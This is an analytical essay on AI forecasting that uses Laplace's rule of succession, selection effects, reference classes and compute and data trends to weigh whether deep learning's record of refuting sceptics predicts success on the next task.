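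Their worst forecasts included some that were too late and some that were too early. The researchers expected a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam paper, well above the best human score. The researchers also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots couldn't. As with Brooks's predictions, progress was slower where a machine has to handle real objects.

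The surveys are less useful for predicting when AI will reach more general milestones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Some gap between the two milestones makes sense, because companies need time to adopt a machine after it exists, but the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey is hard to explain that way. Rewording a question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Many respondents probably had no settled view of such distant dates.

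Predictions without probabilities are hard to judge even when somebody grades every one. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors grade them a year later. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018, a hit rate of 48%. That would be excellent if most people had given the events a one in five chance, but poor if everyone had expected them. The authors say they usually erred by expecting things too soon. In 2023, for example, they predicted that within a year somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, but it took longer.

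### Who was wrong, and about what

The 2021 and 2022 forecasts were much too low, but the studies that show this are only partly independent. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both used MATH and MMLU, and two models, Minerva and GPT-4, accounted for most of the surprise.

A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested a check that would have helped with MATH, which was to look at how scores on other benchmarks had risen after their release. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Few people have tried to do well on a new benchmark, so a low score is weak evidence that it is hard. A forecaster who had used earlier benchmarks as her reference class (the past cases on which she bases a probability for a new one) would still not have expected 50.3% on MATH, but she would have given it far more than a negligible chance.

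By the end of 2024 many forecasters had learned this lesson, and on SWE-bench Verified they seem to have overcorrected. Forecasts may also have improved since 2022 because different people were answering. People who follow AI closely enough to join a survey through an AI newsletter were roughly right about 2025, while the median LEAP expert's forecast was still far too low a year later. Nobody asked both groups the same questions at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the questions.

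The choice of questions probably makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. Organisers tend to pick benchmarks that models are failing and that companies care about, and scores on these are the most likely to jump. Progress was slower than forecast where companies had less reason to compete, as with the altered pictures in Steinhardt's contest. The error on MATH is therefore not a good guide to the error in forecasts about household robots.

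Some revealing forecasts from the 2022 tournament are still open. For example, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters said 1% and experts said 9%. On a logarithmic score, the experts will beat the superforecasters by more than three bits if he does, and the superforecasters will beat the experts by about an eighth of a bit if he doesn't.

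## What can be inferred from a run of successes?

Supporters of deep learning look back at Go, the pronoun puzzles and the mathematics benchmarks and conclude that the next doubter will be wrong too. This is an inductive argument, which means that it reasons from past cases to a new one. Such an argument can be good without being conclusive. Its strongest version is roughly this:

1. Since 2012, critics have named many definite tasks that they said deep learning could not do.
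2. Deep learning has since done a large share of them, often sooner than the experts expected.
3. The critics picked tasks that they thought would be hard, and the tasks came from very different fields.
4. The next task that a critic names will be like the earlier ones in whatever makes a task possible for deep learning.
5. So deep learning will probably do the next task too.

The conclusion is only probable and covers only one task. People who repeat the maxim often mean something much bolder, which the same record supports far less well.

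### Laplace's rule of succession

In the 18th century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how likely the next success is for someone who knows only how many trials have succeeded and failed so far. He started by treating every success rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, his rule of succession gives the next trial a probability of success of

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

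Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Suppose, as the best case for supporters, that critics have named 20 tasks and deep learning has done all 20. The probability that it succeeds at the next task is then 21/22, or about 95%. If it had failed at one of the 20, the probability would be 20/22, or about 91%.

It is much less likely that the next 20 tasks will all succeed. Each new success would lengthen the run and slightly raise the probability of the one after it, so the probability of 20 more in a row is

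21/22 × 22/23 × 23/24 × ... × 40/41 = 21/41, or about 51%.

The probability of success on all of the next 100 tasks is 21/121, or 17%, and it falls towards zero as the number of tasks grows. Someone who reasons by this rule can be very confident about the next task and still reject the universal claim.

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) explain in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* why many people have found this result hard to accept. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked it up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, yet Laplace's rule still gives the conjecture a probability of zero. The statistician Harold Jeffreys complained that the low probability the rule gives after a long run "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

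In 1932 the scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a different starting point. He gave the universal law a probability of one half and spread the other half evenly over all the success rates. If the law is true, 20 successes in 20 trials are certain. If it is false, each of the 21 possible totals, from 0 to 20, is equally likely, so 20 successes have a probability of 1/21. The run therefore favours the law by 21 to 1 and raises its probability from 1/2 to 21/22. The probability that the next 20 trials all succeed is then 98%, compared with 51% when all the probability is spread evenly over the success rates.

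So a supporter can infer the universal claim from 20 successes only by giving it even odds beforehand. Even odds seem reasonable for Goldbach's conjecture, because there could be a mathematical reason why it holds for every number. Sutskever's comparison of networks to brains offers a similar reason for tasks that people can do. Someone who finds the comparison weak and initially gives the universal claim a 1% chance should raise that to 17.5% after the 20 successes.

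A run of 20 successes is also only weak evidence that deep learning can do every task rather than nearly every task. If it could do 95% of tasks, it would still have a 36% chance (0.95^20) of succeeding 20 times in a row. The run therefore favours "every task" over "95% of tasks" by less than 3 to 1.

The starting point also affects the forecast for the next task. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule usually overstates the chance of something that has never happened, because it gives that event a 50% chance on the first trial. In the example, no failure has happened, so this criticism helps the supporters. If failure had only a 10% chance at the start, the chance of one after 20 successes would be 1 in 30 instead of 1 in 22. But a sceptic in 2012 might have given success a 10% chance at the start, and the same calculation would then give a 70% chance (21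 in 30) of success on the next task.

Laplace warned against using the rule carelessly. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he illustrated it with the sun, which he believed had risen 1,826,213 times. The rule then gives a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that it won't rise tomorrow. He immediately added that this figure applies only for someone who knows nothing about why the sun rises.

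The rule also assumes that the trials are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect how probable the results are. For deep learning, this requires the next task to come from the same mixture of tasks as the earlier ones. The record must also be a fair sample of finished trials, and each result must count as separate evidence. All of these assumptions are doubtful. The numbers used to test them below are illustrative, since nobody has a full list of sceptical claims.

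### What people remember

Suppose critics make 100 sceptical claims and deep learning refutes 40 of them. People remember all 40, because a refuted claim makes a good story. They remember only 6 of the other 60, because people rarely write about a task that is still undone. Deep learning has then refuted 87% of the claims people remember (40 of 46), but only 40% of all the claims critics made.

A perfect record can arise in the same way. If people remember only one in a hundred of the claims that still stand, about 98.5% of the claims they remember are refuted. A random list of 20 remembered claims then has about a three-in-four chance of containing only claims that deep learning has refuted. Such a list seems to support the maxim overwhelmingly, even though most of the critics' claims still stand.

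Critics can make the same mistake with failed promises. Someone who collects missed deadlines for driverless cars and forgets the forecasts that came true will think enthusiasts are almost always wrong.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by writing the list down before anybody knows the results, as Brooks did with his predictions and Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks. *An in-progress experiment*, a forum post, tests Laplace's rule this way. Its author listed open mathematical conjectures and will count how many have been solved after three, five and ten years. If the count falls outside the rule's 99% confidence range, the author will trust the rule less. Deep learning has few such lists, and they are short.

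### Claims that are still standing

If the maxim means that deep learning will eventually succeed at a task, a task it hasn't yet solved never counts as a failure. A record that counts only finished tasks will then always be perfect, so "20 out of 20" may mean only that deep learning has solved 20 tasks, with any number still unsolved.

A fairer method is to count how long each claim has stood. Suppose critics made ten claims. Deep learning refuted six of them, which had stood for 18 years in all, or three years on average. The other four are still open and have stood for 22 years in all. Together that is 40 claim-years, one claim-year being one claim standing for one year. The rate is

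6 refutations / 40 claim-years = 0.15 per year.

At a steady rate of 0.15 a year, the chance that a claim is refuted within the next year is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14%. Someone who looked only at the six refuted claims would divide 6 by 18, get a rate of 0.33, and expect a 28% chance. The refuted claims usually lasted about three years, but a typical claim in this example has only about a 36% chance of being refuted within three years.

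Counting time also avoids an ambiguity in Laplace's rule. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years. They have the same evidence, so they ought to agree on the chance that the next decade will be quiet, but one gets 2/3 by treating the past decade as a single trial and the other gets 11/21 by treating it as ten one-year trials.

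Sevilla and Erdil solve this with a formula that gives the same answer whatever the unit of time. After S events in a fixed period T, the probability of no event in a further time t is (1 + t/T)^−(S+1). With six refutations in 40 claim-years, the chance of a refutation in the next claim-year is 1 − (1 + 1/40)^−7, or about 16%. This is a little higher than 14% because the formula adds one imaginary event, much as Laplace's rule does. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is unreliable when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

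A steady rate is a strong assumption. Suppose half of all sceptical claims concern easier tasks and are refuted at a rate of 0.5 a year, while the other half are refuted at 0.02 a year. A new claim has a 21% chance of being refuted within its first year. After five years most of the easier ones are gone, and a surviving claim has only about a 5% chance of being refuted in the following year. In this example, the remaining tasks are harder on average than those behind deep learning's record.

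But as models improve, claims about deep learning's limits can be refuted faster. ARC-AGI-1 went unbeaten for five years and was then beaten within months, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted about half a year. A claim's age is therefore only weak evidence that it won't be refuted later.

### Ten refutations from one model

A single new model often proves many claims wrong at once. AlphaGo did this to both the New York Times's forecast of a hundred years and Coulom's forecast of ten, and GPT-6 Astra overturned expectations about FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. If two models produced ten each of the 20 successes in the example, one could argue that there have been only two trials. Laplace's rule then gives the next model a 3/4 chance of success instead of 21/22.

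That goes too far, because a model that does one task doesn't automatically do the other nine. Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If the results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 successes are worth

20/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 3.6 independent ones,

and the rule gives about 82%. Nobody has measured the real correlation.

A long list of successes is also weaker evidence about future bets when the outcomes depend on one another. A person who bets on 20 tasks that all need better reasoning has made something close to one large bet. She may win all 20 if the next model reasons better, or lose most of them if it doesn't.

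### Like Go, like driving or like predicting a life?

Suppose a company wants a program to pick the best of 100 job applicants, judged by how well they are doing five years later. The program has to read and compare documents, which language models do very well. Its mistakes could also lead to lawsuits, a problem that slowed progress on driverless cars. And it has to predict what will happen to a person, which no method does well.

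The probability of success depends on which group of cases one chooses for comparison. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A forum comment in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* gives an example. A bear is a land mammal, and most land mammals aren't dangerous, but it is also a large predator, and most large predators are.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that versions of this problem affect all the main theories of probability. People usually see it as a difficulty for those who define probability as a frequency, since they have to say which group to count. He thinks it also affects those who treat probability as a person's degree of belief. Someone who feels 80% sure still has to decide which past cases her confidence should be based on.

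Laplace's rule gives very different results depending on whether one counts tasks or years. AI's success looks almost certain if one counts refuted critics, but very unlikely if one counts years without AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a forecasting method that treats each calendar year as one attempt to build AGI, and every attempt so far has failed. With one trial a year since 1956, when AI research began under that name, Laplace's original rule gives the next year a 1 in 72 chance of success. The method Epoch explains uses a more general version, in which the forecaster chooses the probability for the first year.

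Predicting how people's lives turn out is the least familiar of the three comparisons, and it has some of the best measurements. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used a survey that has followed children born in large American cities around 1999. They tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, such as school suspensions, health and household income, from thousands of facts recorded up to age nine. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

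Their measure, R², is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than guessing the average. The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For almost a third of the outcomes, the chosen method did no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a formula using a single fact was 0.01. Height was among the most predictable outcomes, but a formula using only the child's sex and height at nine did about as well as the best of the thousands of models.

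This is weak evidence about deep learning in particular. Cantrell and colleagues had data on only 2,121 families and used standard methods, including some neural networks, but not the newest ones. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses these limitations. It reports a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some of them could train their models on government records of about four million people.

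The best model for those records was a set of decision trees, an older method. It found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked had one. Its F1 score, the usual way to combine these two figures, was 0.59. A transformer trained on people's life histories scored 0.57, and so did a language model given the records as text. More data would probably not have helped much, because the best model improved little beyond 100,000 people.

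Some of the remaining error is luck. Sivak and colleagues simulated the chance involved in conception, pregnancy and failed contraception, and estimated that even a perfect model would score between 0.88 and 0.96. The gap between 0.59 and that ceiling must come from other kinds of luck, from weaknesses in the methods or from missing information. Missing information seems important. A survey of fewer than 1,400 people had asked whether they planned to have children, and a formula based on that answer alone scored 0.64 among them. (The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because births were more common in the survey group.)

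This doesn't refute the universal claim if it is limited to what people can do, since there is no sign that people predict other people's lives any better. But it does show that a run of successes at Go and mathematics is little evidence of how deep learning will do on a task whose answer isn't in the data.

Choosing a narrower class makes the past cases more similar to the new one, but leaves fewer of them. Deep learning has had many successes at board games but none at cooking in a stranger's kitchen. With no finished trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability of success of 1/2, which is only its starting assumption.

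A forecaster can at least make her uncertainty about the class explicit. Suppose she thinks that a task has a 90% chance of success within five years if it is like Go, 30% if it is like driving and 5% if it is like predicting a life. If she finds the three equally plausible for the job applicants, her forecast is about 42%. If she gives them weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, it is about 64%. She can't find the right weights by counting past successes. She has to look at the task and ask how anyone would know that an answer was right, whether the data contain enough information to find it, and how much harm a rare mistake would do.

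### Everywhere, or only where feedback is clear?

In most of deep learning's famous successes, a program or a person could quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. A game of Go has a winner, and a computer can run a piece of code or check a formal proof. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* turns this into a general rule that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the answers are to verify. It also predicts that AI will do every solvable task that is easy to verify.

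This suggests two hypotheses about the record. On the first, deep learning works everywhere. On the second, it works where feedback is clear and seldom works elsewhere. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if deep learning works everywhere) / (probability of the evidence if it works only with clear feedback).

Suppose the evidence is 20 successes in 20 tasks, all with clear feedback, and each task has a 95% chance of success under both hypotheses. The probability of the evidence is then 0.95^20, or 36%, under both. The ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. Someone who was undecided before the 20 successes should still be undecided after them, and after 200 more of the same kind.

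The same record is strong evidence against a different sceptic, who thinks deep learning works on only half of the tasks with clear feedback. If that were true, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be less than one in a million. The record can therefore refute the view that neural networks would fail at Go or mathematics and still leave the universal claim undecided.

A few results on other kinds of task would be better evidence of whether deep learning works everywhere than many more benchmark results. Suppose deep learning has a 90% chance of succeeding at a task without clear feedback if it works everywhere, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Someone who thinks it 50% likely that deep learning works everywhere should move to 90% after one success, or to 10% after one failure. Until she sees such a result, she should give deep learning a 50% chance of succeeding at the next task of this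 kind, however many games and contests it has won.

A record of refuted claims will inevitably include few of these informative cases. A claim counts as refuted only if it concerns a task that outsiders can check. This requirement makes the record trustworthy but also unrepresentative, because such tasks are more likely to offer clear feedback for training.

Both hypotheses are too simple. Births are recorded exactly, so the Dutch models had very clear feedback, but they still did only moderately well. Clear feedback isn't enough if the data leave out what decides the answer. Deep learning has also succeeded where feedback was less clear. Image models learned to draw scenes from five descriptions, although people argued for three years about whether pictures matched them. Language models write decent school essays, although no program can mark an essay as reliably as it can score a game of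 Go. These cases favour the view that deep learning works broadly, but less strongly than a success with no usable feedback would, because the models trained on huge numbers of human examples and often on people's ratings too.

### What the defenders can answer

Defenders of the maxim have a good reply to the charge of selective memory. Many of the tasks on which critics were proved wrong were ones they had chosen because they thought machines would fail at them, so the record may understate how well deep learning does on ordinary tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easier and half are harder, and within five years deep learning can do 90% of the easier ones and 30% of the harder ones, or 60% overall. If critics take 80% of their examples from the harder half, they will be proved wrong on only 42% of them. It would be too pessimistic to use that 42% as the chance of success on a task chosen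 at random.

This reply works when the critic chose the task for a lasting reason and the next task is an ordinary one. It doesn't help with the next task a critic names, for which 42% is the right figure. It is also weaker when the critic only reported what the current model got wrong. Simple sums were hard for GPT-2, but next year's model can often do a task that this year's model narrowly fails.

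Defenders can also point to the variety of the successes. Before 2012, someone could reasonably have thought that neural networks were good only for recognising patterns in pictures and sound. Suppose the chance that they would write olympiad proofs was 5% if that view was right and 80% if they work broadly. The proofs then favour the broad view by 16 to 1, far more than another success with photographs would. Go, translation, programming and mathematics are different enough to rule out most narrow explanations of the record.

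Variety counts against an explanation only if the explanation predicts failure in some of the fields where deep learning succeeded. It doesn't count against the view that deep learning needs clear feedback, because all those fields offer it. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method is general and that the sceptics have been wrong before, but deny that this justifies confidence about different kinds of problems. The defenders' best answer is probably driverless taxis, since city traffic is open-ended and a rare mistake can kill, although the taxis came years late and still need remote help.

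The most personal reply is that people should stop listening to a critic whose arguments keep failing. This is right, and Bayes' rule shows how quickly they should stop. Suppose that only 20% of the claims made by a critic with real insight are proved wrong within five years, compared with 60% of those made by a critic without it. If three of a critic's claims in a row are proved wrong, the odds that she has insight fall by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Someone who started at 50% should now give her only about a 4% chance of having insight.

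A listener then learns almost nothing about the task from her fourth claim. The chance that the claim is wrong is about 59%, which is far from certainty and close to the 60% for a critic who is guessing, so it would also be a mistake to take her doubts as a sign that success is coming.

It also matters why the earlier claims failed. If all three relied on one argument, such as that networks can't learn abstract rules, then people should lose confidence in that argument and its other implications. The failures give no reason to doubt a different argument, such as that data on a nine-year-old don't contain enough information to predict her future. Marcus has been wrong about what networks could learn but has a better record on how reliably they would perform, so his critics should judge the two kinds of claim separately. The same standard applies to enthusiasts, so people should also have less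 confidence in an executive who has wrongly promised driverless cars "within five years" three times.

### The price of a bet

Suppose a careful forecaster gives deep learning an 80% chance of doing some task by the end of next year. A prediction market sells a contract for 90 cents that pays a dollar if deep learning succeeds. If 80% is right, the contract is worth 80 cents on average, so she loses an average of 10 cents on each one she buys. Over 20 such bets she pays $18 and gets back about $16, even though she wins about four times out of five.

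The person on the other side, who bets against deep learning, loses four times out of five and still ends up about $2 ahead. He only needs to think that other people are too sure deep learning will succeed, not that it will fail.

A contract with an 80% chance of paying a dollar is a good buy at 60 cents and a bad one at 90. A strong record makes overpaying more likely, because other bettors have seen it too and push the price up. Anyone who had bet on the five pictures at the 90% that Metaculus forecasters gave for 2023 would have lost the money, though a single miss doesn't prove that the price was too high.

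## Do the reasons for past success still hold?

Laplace meant his rule for someone who knows nothing about why the sun rises. People know a fair amount about why deep learning has succeeded, so they can check whether the causes still hold instead of only counting successes. Its supporters usually credit a general method that improves with compute, rapid growth in compute and data, and researchers who keep finding ways around obstacles. All of these were still producing results in late 2026, but compute can't keep growing this fast for many more years, and human text is running short. None of these causes helps much with a task whose answer isn't in the data.

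### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known account of why general methods win. Rich Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers have repeated one mistake for 70 years. They build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Then progress levels off, and a simpler method that can use far more computing power overtakes their program. He says they repeat the mistake because they assume computing power is fixed, when it becomes massively cheaper in little more than the time a research project takes.

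Chess is his first example. Many researchers had built programs around human understanding of the game, and when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching a huge number of positions, they complained that people didn't play by brute force. He tells similar stories about Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

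The essay supports the maxim less directly than people often assume. Sutton recommends search as well as learning, and one of his examples, Deep Blue's victory, involved little learning. His argument favours whatever method makes the best use of growing compute, which might not be deep learning in 2035. He picked his examples after he knew which methods had won, and he doesn't discuss general methods that used a lot of compute and still failed.

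Many people cite the essay as a reason to build bigger language models, but Sutton doubts that these models follow his advice. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

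Sutton's main objection is that a model trained on text learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. An ordinary conversation contains nothing that shows whether the model said the right thing. Patel replied that models trained on olympiad problems do have a goal, which is to solve them. Sutton thought mathematics was different, because a machine can compute what follows from an assumption but has to learn what follows from an action in the physical world. Patel then asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton said it could in principle, but researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it and lost to other approaches.

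Reasoning models are a partial test of that claim, because companies train them first on text and then by trial and error. This has worked very well in mathematics and programming. GPT-6 Astra also worked out the rules of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 by trying things, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models only mimic people. But Astra kept what it learned in notes, and its weights didn't change as it played, so the result doesn't refute Sutton's complaint that language models don't keep learning as animals do.

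### How long can compute keep growing?

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Chips give only about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so most of that growth came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. A tenfold increase takes about 18 months at a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, but it would take almost nine years if companies held their spending steady and relied only on better chips.

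Spending on AI can't keep multiplying. In his November 2025 interview with Sutskever, Patel put investment in AI at about 1% of GDP. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 16% after four years, close to the share that Americans spend on health care. The largest training runs could keep growing for somewhat longer than total spending, because companies could use more of their chips for a single run, but that would only postpone the slowdown.

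Another Epoch study from 2024 found that electricity would probably be the tightest constraint on training runs in 2030, followed by the supply of chips. By its estimate, a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would still be feasible by then. A run of that size would need several gigawatts, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. Training compute could therefore plausibly keep growing fast until about 2030, but a forecast for 2040 shouldn't assume that it will.

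Companies also have to pay for running their models. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.80 for every dollar it earned, though some of that spending was stock for its staff. In September it launched a mid-range model at a fifth of its flagship's price, as part of a price war with Anthropic. Price wars make it harder for the companies to pay for the next generation of chips.

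But demand is growing very quickly. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $11.6 billion, so the two companies' combined revenue was running at about $73 billion a year. That is more than twice the combined rate for the two companies and xAI at the end of 2025.

In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute, the philosopher Toby Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One of his arguments concerns the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. When this training takes up 1% of a model's compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half, the same step multiplies the total by 5.5. Sutskever said in the 2025 interview that companies already used more compute for this training than for the initial training on text, though he was relying on Twitter posts. If he was right, companies had already used up the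 increases that add little to total compute before 2026 began.

### Running short of text

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the useful stock of public, human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that companies would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens that year, a twentieth of the stock. Under the Hoffmann team's scaling rule, a model trained on 20 times as much text should use 400 times as much compute. If compute kept growing at its recent rate, the largest training runs would reach that level around 2028.

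Trial and error gets round this shortage because the model produces its own attempts, but it learns little from each one. Sutskever explains in the interview that a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it receives a single score, which the training program applies to every step. If the score is pass or fail, the whole attempt provides at most one bit of information. He expects "value functions", which estimate partway through an attempt how well it is going, to make this training more efficient. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows she has made a mistake before the game ends.

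Companies also have to choose the problems that a model practises on, and Sutskever suspects that they pick ones resembling the benchmarks, often without meaning to. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. If he is right, a high score in programming contests is weaker evidence of skill at other programming for a model than for a person.

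### New ideas

In 2023 Sutskever said that researchers find a way round each obstacle within six months or a year. Whether they still can depends on the supply of new ideas, and there is plenty of money to look for them. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories, which had together raised $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product.

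Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is one of them. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the company had published no notable model or paper by July 2026, when Nvidia invested in it after looking at its secret research. The deal gives Safe Superintelligence about ten times as much compute, and Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Outsiders can't check that research. Nvidia's engineers are good judges of such work, but Nvidia also gains when a customer commits to its chips.

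Ideas may be scarcer than money. In the 2025 interview, Sutskever complained that there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit", because scaling had worked so reliably that everyone did the same thing. He doesn't think a new idea needs the biggest computers. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he reckons are together about as powerful as two of today's.

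Patel objected that the transformer became famous only as people tested it at larger and larger sizes, so a laboratory with 50 ideas and little compute might not be able to tell which one was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that his company had enough compute to convince itself and everyone else. Eight months later he made the deal with Nvidia. The deal fits Patel's objection, but a company that had found an idea that worked would also make one.

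### What Sutskever has given up and what he has kept

Sutskever said in November 2025 that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out". He thought that 100 times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He thinks current models don't generalise as well as people do. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, he says, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, so they must have a better way of learning. He takes this as proof that a better method exists, although he admits that neurons might do more computing than researchers think, which would make it harder to copy.

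Sutskever clarified a few days later that current methods would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). Some reports had taken his original statement to mean that progress was about to stop.

Sutskever clearly rejects the scale-only claim here, but he still holds to the maxim. In the same interview, Patel mentioned DeepSeek's suggestion that it may be hard to train a network to judge a half-finished solution. Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning" and said that it might be difficult, but that there was nothing deep learning couldn't do. *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes a speech at the University of Toronto in which he said that AI will one day do everything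 people can do. When Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a person, he said 5 to 20 years, so nobody could call his forecast wrong before late 2045.

LeCun is harsher about the current approach. According to a September 2026 Alliancy article, he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has underestimated them before, most clearly with his claim about the object on a moving table. But he has worked for years on an alternative that learns from video how the world behaves, and it also uses deep networks. The systems Sutton wants, which would learn from experience, could well use deep networks too.

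These three prominent doubters disagree with the big companies about what the networks should learn from, but they aren't betting against deep learning in the broad sense. This makes the maxim more likely to hold, but also less informative. If language models stalled in 2028 and a different kind of network replaced them, the doubters would have been right about language models and the maxim would still have held. But an investor who had bought shares in a language model company because of the maxim would have lost money.

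### Progress in 2026

Measured progress showed no sign of stopping in 2026. Epoch's index kept rising at its recent pace until at least September, well into what Sutskever expected to be the new age of research. The progress also doesn't depend on a single company. Zvi notes in *AI #195*, one of his weekly newsletters, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index in November.

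In *AI #196*, Zvi credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He says Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to 76,000. This is a newsletter's account, and even when a computer has checked a proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. If the proof holds, it goes far beyond the contest problems that language models were solving in 2025.

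The gains have been uneven. In *AI #197*, Zvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways. This is one user's impression, though it fits Sutskever's description of models that score well and then do odd things.

None of this refutes Ord, who expects the slowing to start in 2027, or Sutskever, who expected improvements to continue. OpenAI has started to publish the perplexity of its models after their initial training on text, which may provide better evidence. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Because the figure leaves out the effects of later training, it could show whether the gains from training on text are dwindling even while benchmark scores keep rising for other reasons.

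### Are all learning problems alike?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether the causes of past success carry over to new kinds of problems. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, they describe the field's central dogma as the belief that solving a new problem takes only training examples. They think this belief hides the differences between perception, judgment and social prediction.

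In a perception problem, such as transcribing speech, the answer is in the data and people mostly agree on it. In a judgment problem, such as marking an essay or deciding whether a post is hate speech, reasonable people disagree. In social prediction, such as predicting who will commit a crime or do well in a job, the outcome hasn't happened yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor also offer an explanation for the overconfidence. Neural network researchers spent decades hearing that their method wouldn't work, and then proved the doubters wrong. They now take the claim that nobody can predict crime or job performance for one more uninformed objection. Sutton's essay doesn't reassure Narayanan and Kapoor, because all its examples have clear right answers. They contrast these with a car-financing project in which the data scientists struggled even to decide what their program should predict.

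This argument has held up poorly on problems of judgment, where deep learning has made real progress. One reader objected at the time that language isn't a narrow field like chess, and language models have since learned to write, summarise and answer questions about almost anything. The argument about social prediction has held up much better.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of social prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues described in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2020. It used the survey of American children that Cantrell and colleagues used again in 2026. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 facts about each of some 4,200 families, collected in interviews between the child's birth and age nine. The teams also received the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict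 them for the other half.

They predicted six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, how much material hardship the household suffered, whether it was evicted, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training. The best entries reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average for every child.

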